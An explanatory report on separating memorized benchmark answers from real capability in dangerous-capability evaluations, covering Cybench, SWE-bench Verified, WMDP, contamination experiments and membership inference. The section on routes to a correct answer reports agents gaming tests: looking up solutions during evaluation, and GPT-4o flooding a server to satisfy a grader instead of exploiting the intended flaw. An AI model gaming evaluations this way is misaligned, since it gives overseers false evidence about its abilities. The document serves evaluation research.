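# Telling memorized answers from general capability in dangerous-capability evaluations

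## What a high score can mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run these tests. The results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it to the public.

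Language models learn from text, much of it from the web, where many of the test questions and their solutions are posted. A high score on a hacking test could mean that the model is good at hacking, that it saw the answers in training, or that it found them during the test, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### What the evaluations decide

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties test results to required safeguards. It sets two thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical threshold could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

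In August 2026, after tests and expert assessments of its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at the Critical level on September 1, after further testing. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it on September 3 with stronger protections against harmful cyber use (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

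Much of the research on memorized answers uses public benchmarks, since outsiders can inspect the items:

- **Cybench** is a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, hacking exercises that a contestant solves by submitting a secret string, the flag, hidden in a target system. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, drew them from four competitions.
- **SWE-bench Verified** is a set of 500 real faults in open-source Python software, each of which the model must fix well enough to pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as one of several measures of model autonomy, at that time a risk category in the Preparedness Framework.
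- **WMDP**, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of several thousand multiple-choice questions with which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Cybench scores have become harder to interpret over time. In 2024, the best agents (models that run commands and act on the results over many steps) solved only challenges that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes. Two later Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, solved every Cybench challenge the company ran, according to *Section 3* of an online digest of the Mythos Preview system card. Models got much better at hacking in between, but the benchmark's protection against memorized answers also weakens as developers train new models on newer text. Zhang and colleagues had chosen challenges from 2022 to 2024 to limit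 overlap with training data, and nearly half of them postdated the training cutoff of every model tested except one.

In psychology, construct validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects the trait it claims to measure. Kearns (2025) applies the concept to AI in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, arguing that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular benchmark. As part of the remedy, Kearns proposes using many benchmarks together so that the faults of any one matter less. This works well for random errors such as mislabelled answers, but probably less well for leaked answers, which push scores upward and may affect many popular benchmarks at once.

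### Routes to a correct answer

For example, the Cybench challenge MOTP targets a web server that requires a username, a password and several one-time codes. The agent gets a copy of the server's source code with a dummy flag in place of the real one, which is on the server. One file in the copy reveals the username and password. Another compares the one-time codes so loosely that the server accepts a value of the wrong type, "true", in place of the right number.

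An agent that reads the code, spots both faults and writes the exploit has used **transferable skill**, meaning skill that also works on similar tasks whose answers the model has not seen. It should therefore also be able to exploit a different server with similar faults.

**Verbatim recall** earns the same point without that work. Many CTF contestants publish write-ups after a competition. If the training data included a write-up of MOTP, it would be contaminated, meaning that it contained test items, their answers or close variants. A model that had also memorized the write-up, meaning that it had stored that specific content, could submit the flag from memory or replay the published steps.

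**Recall of a close variant** is harder to classify. The model may never have seen MOTP but may remember another challenge with almost the same code, or a text that describes the solution in passing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that in one SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5.2 supplied a parameter that the task description did not call for, and its reasoning drew on the software's later release notes. Human experts also use what they remember from earlier problems, and there is no sharp line between remembering a near-identical solution and knowing a technique. An evaluator can measure how much a new task can differ from the familiar one before the model starts to fail.

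A high score can also come from **lookup during the test**. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman use the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent reaches information that improperly reveals the solution, on the internet or in files left in the test environment. CAISI points out that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. A late publication date therefore protects against training on the answers but not against looking them up online.

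A high score can also come from a **shortcut in the test itself**, where the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman call this grader gaming. In one CAISI test, an agent had to knock out a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, but GPT-4o flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. This is a kind of attack, but its success gives little evidence about whether the model can exploit that flaw.

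A single run can mix these routes. Zhang and colleagues also broke each Cybench challenge into smaller questions. In one run on MOTP, GPT-4o failed to name the file with the loose comparison, but the next question included the file's name. The model then identified the faulty operator, worked out what kind of value would get past it, and captured the flag. A remembered fragment can help in the same way as that hint, getting a model past the one step it could not manage while it does everything else by skill.

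### Seen, stored and used

People often conflate three questions about contamination that need different evidence: whether the item was in the training data, whether the model memorized it, and whether the model succeeded because it had memorized it.

Researchers with access to the training data can search it to find out whether it contained the item. Finding the item doesn't show that the model stored it, because models train on far more text than they can reproduce. To show that, researchers have to get the model to produce something specific, such as the exact wording of an answer nobody could guess. Exposure can also help a model that hasn't stored the answer. For example, a model trained on a thousand CTF write-ups may have learned the techniques in them, much as people learn to hack.

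The causal question is whether the model would have failed without the stored answer. The cleanest experiment would be to train the same model twice, once with the item and once without it, and compare how often each version succeeds on that item. The difference is the effect of exposure. Few people can afford to do this with a large model, so most methods use a substitute, such as a fresh item of the same kind and difficulty.

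The table below sets exposure against skill, leaving aside lookup, shortcuts and luck.

| What happened in training | Model has the skill | Model lacks the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the item and stored the answer | Passes; also passes a fresh item | Passes; fails a fresh item |
| Saw the item but did not store the answer | Passes; also passes a fresh item | Fails; also fails a fresh item |
| Never saw the item | Passes; also passes a fresh item | Fails; also fails a fresh item |

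Both models in the top row have seen the item, stored the answer and passed, but only one of them can do the task. Even a perfect detector of training exposure or of storage could not distinguish them. Direct evidence that a model answered from memory doesn't establish whether it can do the task either, because a capable model may recall an answer it could also have worked out.

### Overstating and understating the risk

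An evaluator who counts recall as skill overstates the risk. Suppose a model can solve 12 of Cybench's 40 challenges through skill and has memorized the flags for 14 of the others. It scores 26 out of 40, or 65 percent, but it can solve only 30 percent without recall.

The opposite error is to dismiss a real skill as recall, which understates the risk. Suppose the evaluator learns that 32 of the 40 challenges were in the training data and gives no credit for any of them. Even a model that could solve all 40 unaided would then score only 20 percent. Dropping the 32 from the count is fairer, but eight challenges make a very noisy test. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would solve two or fewer, or six or more, over a quarter of the time. The eight may also differ from the rest, for example by being newer or more obscure.

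These errors are not equally serious. If Astra's results had come from remembered answers, OpenAI would have paused work and restricted a useful model unnecessarily. If the company had wrongly attributed them to memory, it might have released, with ordinary safeguards, a model that can break into well-protected systems. False alarms do harm beyond delay, since people stop heeding tests that repeatedly raise them, but these evaluations exist to prevent the second error.

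Another reason to be careful about marking scores down is that they may already be too low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that most risk evaluations lean toward underestimating the worst case. Broken test items are one cause of low scores. When OpenAI had software developers check 1,699 items from the original SWE-bench, it discarded 68.3 percent of them, mostly for vague instructions or for hidden tests that could reject a correct fix. GPT-4o's score rose from 16 percent on the original set to 33.2 percent on the filtered set, SWE-bench Verified, although a somewhat easier mix of tasks may explain part of the rise.

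A single benchmark can have some flaws that raise scores and others that lower them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. Some of its tests are so strict that they fail working solutions, and others check so little that they pass incomplete ones. Leaked answers also raise scores. If an evaluator corrects only for leaks, the overly strict tests still lower the score, so the corrected score may be further from the truth than the raw one.

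How much recall matters also depends on what the model recalls. A memorized flag is useless outside its own challenge, but a memorized laboratory procedure may help an attacker. Li and colleagues think that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but that a high score does not prove a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon.

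### How researchers score a detector

Many methods for finding memorized text start from the model's **loss**, the penalty it receives for its predictions. A language model reads a text piece by piece (the pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss on a text of n tokens is

loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and so on. If the model gives every actual token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69 with natural logarithms. At 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. Text that a model has memorized tends to have a very low loss, but so does text that anyone could predict, such as a standard software licence. A low loss is therefore a clue that needs a comparison. Often the comparison comes from a reference model, one whose training data is known to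 include or exclude the text in question.

A detector turns such clues into a suspicion score for each item and flags every item above a threshold. Its **true positive rate** is the share of seen items it flags, and its **false positive rate** is the share of unseen items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

When few items have leaked, even a detector with a fairly low false positive rate can flag more unseen items than seen ones. Suppose a model has seen 50 of a benchmark's 500 items, and the detector has a true positive rate of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. It flags 30 of the seen items and 45 of the 450 unseen ones, so only 40 percent of the 75 flagged items were in the training data.

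Researchers use the **AUC** (area under the curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random seen item a higher score than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two seen items score 3 and 5 and two unseen items score 1 and 4, the seen item scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A detector with a respectable AUC may still perform poorly at the low false positive rates that matter, finding almost no seen items at a rate of 1 percent.

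To calculate any of these figures, researchers need items that they already know were or were not in a model's training data. They mostly get them from models whose training data is public or that they train themselves, and then have to assume that the detector works about as well on a commercial model whose training data is secret.

### What an evaluator can see

The choice of method depends heavily on what the evaluator can access. An evaluator with **outputs only** can question the model, try to make it repeat test answers, change the test items and read the record of what an agent did. With **token probabilities**, the evaluator can also calculate the loss and use the detectors built on it. Access to **weights and training data** allows the most. Researchers can alter the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, to see what breaks, and they can search the training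 data for the test items.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a similar scale of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, with more information about the model at each step. They argue that wider access would reduce false negatives (dangerous capabilities that the tests miss). Wider access also brings security risks, but they think technical measures and safeguards borrowed from other industries can probably contain them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what counts as appropriate.

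Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. An outsider can then inspect every weight and still have no direct way to check whether a test item was in the data.

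## How much exposure to test items raises scores

Most researchers can't afford to train a large model both with and without the test items, but several teams have done it with smaller models. *LeakScale* (2026) argues for studying contamination this way, as an experimental treatment whose effect on the score can be measured.

### Copies of a mathematics test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, using MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (weights), on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so the total stayed at 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.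 For the largest model, one copy made up about 0.02 percent of the training text and 100 copies about 2 percent.

Up to 10 copies of the test problems had little effect on the share the models solved. At around 100 copies the share rose sharply, and at the highest numbers of copies it reached a ceiling. Almost all of the increase came from recall. The uncontaminated models could solve almost none of the problems, and the contaminated models fell back to that level when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them.

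The loss was much more sensitive than the score. To see what a single copy was worth, the researchers fitted a curve to the loss on the test solutions:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation spent on training, C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean training data, E came out at 3.594. Almost all the contaminated models got below that, including most of those that had seen only one copy. Taken literally, one copy was worth more than unlimited training on clean text, although this extrapolates a long way from five small models. The same single copy barely changed the number of problems solved, so a detector based on loss could find real exposure that had no effect on the score.

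### Why long answers are harder to memorize

To recite a solution, a model has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99 percent, it has a 37 percent chance of reciting a 100-token solution and a 0.7 percent chance of reciting a 500-token solution.

Prediction usually improves along the way, because the model has more of the memorized text to go on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t was roughly E + A × t^(−α), where E is now the loss that remains however far into the solution the model gets. Adding up the losses gives the approximate chance of reciting a solution of T tokens:

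P(T) ≈ exp[ −E(T − 1) − (A / (1 − α)) × (T^(1−α) − 1) ].

The model's chance of reciting a solution falls exponentially with the solution's length when E is well above zero, as after light contamination. When E is close to zero and α is below 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If α is instead above 1, the model becomes certain so quickly that the chance levels off, and the model can recite even very long solutions.

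The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, matters for the same reason. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so it keeps reproducing the memorized answer as long as the right token ranks first. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and a single wrong token can make it depart from the memorized answer. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of models that had seen 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, down to the level of uncontaminated models.

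Schaeffer and colleagues go too far in calling high temperature a "truth serum" that separates memory from skill, because none of their models could solve the problems without memorized answers. A model that works out a long solution step by step would probably also make more mistakes at a high temperature.

Multiple-choice tests require much less memorization. The scorer often just compares the probabilities that the model gives to a few listed answers, so exposure only has to make the correct answer more probable than the others. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven such tests into the training data of models that also trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

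| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

The 350-million-parameter model is about the size of the largest one in the MATH study. Four copies of the test raised its score by 11 points, while 10 copies of MATH had almost no effect. The recitation formula would predict such a gap from the difference in answer length, though the tests also differ in other ways.

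This suggests that scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as WMDP are especially easy to inflate, and that long agent tasks are harder to pass from memory alone. An agent that attacks a server may need dozens of commands, and the server's replies can differ from those in a published write-up. But the difficulty depends on how much the model has to recall, which can be very little even in a long task. A CTF flag is a short string, and in MOTP, the challenge with the loosely compared one-time codes, remembering that the server accepts "true" would get an agent past the hardest step. These inferences are drawn from results on mathematics problems and quiz questions, not from tests of agents.

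### What later training does to memorized answers

Further training on new text weakens the effect of exposure to test questions. Bordt and colleagues gave a small model up to 144 copies of test questions fairly early in training, then continued with clean text. After five times the usual full amount of training, the advantage on those questions disappeared. Some of it remained when they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, so the later text has to be new to remove the advantage completely. They also inserted four copies of four tests partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Scores rose by an average of 17 points, but 87 percent of that gain was gone after 13 percent of the remaining training.

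The effect of exposure also depends on when in training it happens. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and inserted test items up to 256 times. When the items appeared only in the first quarter of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, the finished model had not memorized them. Items that appeared only in the last quarter were memorized more strongly than items spread throughout training.

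Supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model trains on example questions with good answers, can improve or worsen a contaminated model's test results. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, loss on the test fell for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, stayed the same for those that had seen 10, and rose for those that had seen more. They suspect that the heavily contaminated models forgot test solutions faster than they learned mathematics. If so, a worse result after fine-tuning may mean that a model has lost memorized answers rather than skill.

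### From small models to frontier models

Frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) are far larger than any of these and train on far more text. Greater size increases the effect of exposure to test items, but more training text reduces it. Bordt and colleagues held the amount of training text fixed and found that four copies added 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. Wei and colleagues found that their larger models memorized from fewer copies, and that a single copy was enough to raise scores on three of their tests. They also found that the same number of copies had less effect when they trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion.

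A single copy of a long solution early in a frontier model's training therefore probably raises its score very little. Short answers that appear many times, or late in training, are a more serious concern, and popular CTF challenges may have several write-ups each. This is an inference from models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are too small to show how recall combines with real skill when a model has plenty of both.

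### Which items leak

A leaked answer raises the score only on items that the model would otherwise have failed. Suppose a model can solve half of a 500-item test without leaked answers, and then 150 answers leak and it gets all of those items right. Its score rises from 50 to 80 percent if it would have failed all 150 without the leak, and stays at 50 percent if it would have passed them all.

This makes it difficult to correct scores for leaked items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) sets the score on every leaked item to zero. That gives 50 percent in the first case, which is right, but 20 percent in the second, which is too low. Dropping the leaked items gives the wrong score in both cases. The result is 71 percent in the first, because the remaining items are unusually easy, and 29 percent in the second, because they are unusually hard.

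Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add some test items at known rates. The developer can then learn what memorized items look like in that model and estimate two probabilities for every other item: c, that it leaked, and p, that the model would have solved it without the leak. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is the average over all items of

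c × p + (1 − c) × y.

The method keeps the actual result for an item that almost certainly didn't leak and substitutes the estimate for one that almost certainly did. In simulations with the Hubble models, which come in contaminated and clean pairs, ten spiked items were enough to calibrate simple estimates of c, but estimating p took much more data. The method also needs the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can add items to the training data.

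### Soft contamination

Apart from a few variants, these experiments used exact copies of test items. Training data can also contain texts that pose the same problem in other words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a text a semantic duplicate if a model can learn from it everything it needs to solve the test item. For example, one item in MBPP, a test of simple Python programming, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contained a function that does the same thing with different code and variable names.

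The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers have published. They converted each passage in all of the fine-tuning data and a 1 percent sample of the pretraining text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test item, they compared embeddings to find the closest passages, then used a language model to check whether each passage was a true duplicate.

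The researchers found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76 percent of the problems in a CodeForces test of competitive programming. They consider these figures lower bounds, since the judge missed up to 30 percent of one type of duplicate and the search covered little of the pretraining text. False matches could also inflate the figures, because each item had 100 candidates and even a small error rate can produce a spurious match. To limit this, the researchers had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. Standard filters, most of which look for overlapping text, would have removed few of the duplicates, with the best single filter catching 6.5 percent.

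To measure how exposure affects scores, the team split three tests in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half (the "seen" half). They then tested the model on both halves and on a related test. MuSR consists of murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles.

| Test | Before | After exact copies (seen / unseen) | After semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) | Related test (before / after duplicates) |
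|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66% | 88% / 87% | 86% / 86% | 28% / 29% |
| ZebraLogic | 37% | 48% / 43% | 39% / 36% | 50% / 49% |
| MBPP | 46% | 63% / 49% | 55% / 54% | 55% / 67% |

Training on duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries raised scores just as much on the other half. Passages with similar embeddings that weren't duplicates barely helped, so a shared topic doesn't explain the gain. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles made almost no difference, and one combination of changes lowered the score to 28 percent. That result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the test, an error its developers have since fixed. The MBPP gain on unseen items is about twice the standard error of each score, so chance may explain some of it.

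Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a lower rate of duplication, closer to what they had found in real training data: about 4 duplicates of a given item per 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than the same models fine-tuned without duplicates. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model fine-tuned without duplicates got worse. The test was also less realistic than this rate suggests. The rate comes from MBPP's simple programming tasks, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR, and duplicating 125 mysteries at once made MuSR 5 percent of the fine-tuning data.

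### Shallow gains and ordinary learning

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow when it extends to unseen items of the same test but not to related tests. The MuSR gain looks shallow by this definition, but the MBPP gain carried over to HumanEval, another programming test. The evidence for shallowness is weak, however. Olmo 3 scored near chance on the detective stories used as MuSR's related test, so it may have been unable to show an improvement there. ZebraLogic's related test consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids.

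The fine-tuning data also included step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo 3 may have learned a method for solving murder mysteries. This could explain why the Hubble models, which saw questions with answers but no worked solutions during pretraining, mostly did no better on unseen items. Even training on paraphrases of a question from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, did not help them answer the original.

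Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may simply train on examples of every common task, and that the resulting model could be useful even if all its generalization is shallow. Such a model could also be dangerous. A model that learned from CTF write-ups how to exploit a fault on unfamiliar servers has a real skill. But if it can exploit the fault only in a CTF challenge, with a hint in the description and a flag at the end, its score overstates how much it could help an attacker. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by testing the same skill in a different setting, provided that the model already scores well above chance there.

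## Membership inference on single items

Evaluators who can't search a model's training data have to infer from the model's behaviour whether the data included a given item. Researchers call this membership inference. The literature calls the methods attacks because the idea comes from privacy research, where the person making the inference is an adversary. If the attacks worked well on single items, an evaluator could use them to set aside every question in a benchmark such as WMDP that was in the training data.

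### The loss threshold and Min-K%

The simplest attack flags an item x when the model's loss on it is below a chosen threshold τ:

loss(x) < τ.

Since easy text also has a low loss, most later attacks try to correct for difficulty. One divides the loss by the text's size after zlib compression, because repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict. Another subtracts a reference model's loss on the same text. The neighbourhood attack swaps a few words and measures how much the loss changes.

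Min-K% looks only at the hardest tokens. It takes the k percent of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms. If there are m such tokens, with probabilities q₁ to qₘ, then

Min-K%(x) = (1/m) × (log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₘ),

and the attack flags the item when this average is above a threshold. The reasoning is that unseen text usually contains a few tokens that the model finds very unlikely, whereas training on the text makes even those less surprising.

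Suppose a ten-token line from a CTF write-up includes two tokens of the flag, and k is 20. A model that has never seen the flag might give each of those tokens a probability of 0.001, for a score of −6.9. A model that has partly memorized the flag might give each 0.5, for a score of −0.7. The other eight tokens are ordinary English and don't affect the score.

### LiRA

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) is much more expensive, because it gives each item its own standard of comparison. The evaluator:

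1. trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so that about half of the models see item x;
2. calculates every reference model's loss on x;
3. fits one normal distribution to the losses of the models that saw x, and another to the losses of those that didn't;
4. calculates the target model's loss on x and compares how likely that loss is under the two distributions.

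The score is the ratio

LiRA(x) = p_in(loss(x)) / p_out(loss(x)),

where p_in is the distribution for models that saw x and p_out the one for models that didn't. Suppose the losses average 2.0 for models that saw the item and 2.2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.05, the ratio is about 2.7, which favours the view that it saw the item. If the loss is 2.1, halfway between the averages, the ratio is 1 and the evaluator has learned nothing. An easy text is no longer suspicious just for being easy, since the models that never saw it also have a low loss on it.

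### Near-chance results on the Pile

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five of the less compute-intensive attacks, including the loss threshold and Min-K%, on open models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The researchers took seen texts from its training portion and unseen texts from its separate test portion, so the two groups were much alike.

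Most of the attacks did little better than guessing. Across the whole Pile, the AUC for the largest model was 0.513 with the loss threshold, 0.521 with Min-K% and 0.558 with the comparison to a reference model. Code from GitHub was the only data on which any attack exceeded 0.6.

Duan and colleagues gave two reasons. The first is that language models train on an enormous amount of text, most of it only about once, so a single text leaves little trace. In support, they found that the attacks improved steadily on models that had made more passes through their data. The second is that unseen text often overlaps with training text. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia texts also appeared in the training data, compared with 76.9 percent for GitHub code.

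These results didn't show whether the traces were too faint to detect or the attacks were too weak. LiRA might have done better, but it requires training many reference models, which was too expensive.

### What stronger attacks achieve

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, all similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used 128 reference models for each attack. Using 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 percent, so their results are probably close to the best that LiRA can do in this setting.

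When the models trained once on about 20 tokens per parameter, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC was 0.553 for the model with 1 billion, with no steady trend between those sizes. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained every model on the same amount of text, the larger models were easier to attack.

Repeating training texts helped the attack more. Against a 44-million-parameter model that went through its data once, the attack had an AUC of 0.620. When the model saw half the data twice, with the same total amount of training, the AUC rose to 0.744, although the attack identified hardly any more of the training texts at low false positive rates. Many results for individual texts were also close to chance and could flip if the model was trained on the same data in a different order.

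A more recent experiment is closer to how developers train real models. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. OLMo's developers had already published a model from the same stage, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions. This model served as an almost perfect reference model, which no outside evaluator would have for a commercial system.

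In 85 percent of the 4,832 pairs where the model saw the inserted document once, that document's probability rose more than its partner's, which is clear evidence of an effect on average. But the documents varied too much for a single threshold to classify them reliably one at a time. The attack had an AUC of 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1 percent it found only 3.8 percent of the seen documents. Without a reference model, the AUC was 0.519 for the loss threshold and 0.527 for Min-K%.

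The attack detected scientific papers much more often when the model had trained on them repeatedly. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it found 6 percent of papers after one exposure, 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. They suggest that an evaluator with a good reference model could detect a popular CTF write-up that appears on many websites, which is also the kind most likely to raise a score. Detection also varied with the type of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack found 52 percent of Stack Exchange question-and-answer posts that the model had trained on once, but only 5.5 percent of full-length papers.

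Membership inference may work on some question sets even though it fails on most text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with carefully matched seen and unseen texts, and the best attacks had an average AUC of only 0.68. But on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, five of the better attacks had AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00 against the newer OLMo 3. Ordinary mathematical writing from the web was about as hard to detect as other text, and the number of copies in the training data didn't explain the difference. The paper did not test hacking challenges or biology questions, so it isn't clear whether detection would work on those.

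### Dates and near-copies

Earlier papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 on large models. Many of them used texts from before a model's training cutoff as the seen group and texts from after it as the unseen group. The two groups then differ in subject and vocabulary as well as membership, so an attack can score well by detecting the difference in date.

Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by replacing their unseen Wikipedia texts with articles written from August 2023 onwards. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss threshold's AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.680, and the reference comparison's rose from 0.579 to 0.796. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a result by Das and others in which a classifier got a high AUC on such date-split sets without querying the language model.

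Mismatched texts can also make an attack look weaker than it is. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching their texts by date, quality and wording, the AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the loss threshold by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib method by 0.31. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a date-split test overstates the AUC of every attack.

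The same problem would arise if an evaluator compared Cybench challenges from 2022 with new ones from 2026. Software and challenge design change over four years, so a model could have a lower loss on the old challenges even if it had never seen them.

Near-copies cause a different problem, because unseen texts that closely resemble the training data are hard to tell from seen ones. When Duan and colleagues kept only unseen texts that had little overlap with the training data, the AUC of Min-K% on medical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. It rose because they had removed the hardest cases, which an evaluator can't do in practice.

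They also replaced a single random token in texts that the models had seen. The loss threshold then classified none of the altered texts as seen, even at a setting where it wrongly classified 10 percent of truly unseen texts as seen. Replacing words with others of similar meaning had a weaker effect, but the attacks still usually classified the altered texts as unseen.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" because of near-copies like these. A membership attack can miss a paraphrase that contains the whole solution and flag a new question that only shares stock phrases with old ones.

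Training on related text also raises the probability a model assigns to text it has never seen. In the OLMo 2 experiment, most of the inserted text consisted of scientific papers, and the model got better at predicting papers in general. The log-probability per token rose by an average of 0.042 for papers it had never seen, and having seen a particular paper added only another 0.023. Similarly, a model that has trained on thousands of CTF write-ups will probably have a lower loss on an unseen write-up than a reference model without that training. Only a comparison with other unseen write-ups would show that the low loss is not specific to this one.

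### How far to trust a flagged item

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which the model has seen 10 percent, and an attack has a true positive rate of 5 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. This is slightly better than the basic attack on OLMo 2 with its nearly perfect reference model. The hypothetical attack flags 5 of the 100 seen items and 9 of the 900 unseen ones, so the probability that the model has seen a flagged item is 5/14, or 36 percent.

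The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence about whether the model has seen an item. The model has seen 95 of the 986 unflagged items, or 9.6 percent, compared with 10 percent of all items. Removing the flagged items would leave nearly all the contamination in place, and most of the items removed would be clean.

The 36 percent figure is correct only if the evaluator knows the false positive rate. If the rate were actually 3 percent, the attack would flag 27 unseen items instead of 9, and the probability that a flagged item was in the training data would fall to 16 percent.

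Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* that nobody can establish an attack's false positive rate on a given item for a commercial model. This rate is the probability that the attack would flag the item if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring it directly would require retraining the model many times without the item. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford the training if they did.

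Researchers usually estimate the false positive rate from other items that the model can't have seen, but that is different from the rate for the item being tested. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine an item on which half of all models would have a very low loss by chance, even without training on it, while every comparison item always has a high loss. The estimate from the comparison items would be zero, but the true rate for the tested item would be 50 percent.

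Finding suitable comparison items is also difficult. Items from after the training cutoff differ in date from the items being tested. Items from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they can only show whether the model saw very recent material, and developers don't always report cutoffs accurately. A developer may have last collected pages from a website a year before the official cutoff, so that items published there just before the cutoff were never in the training data.

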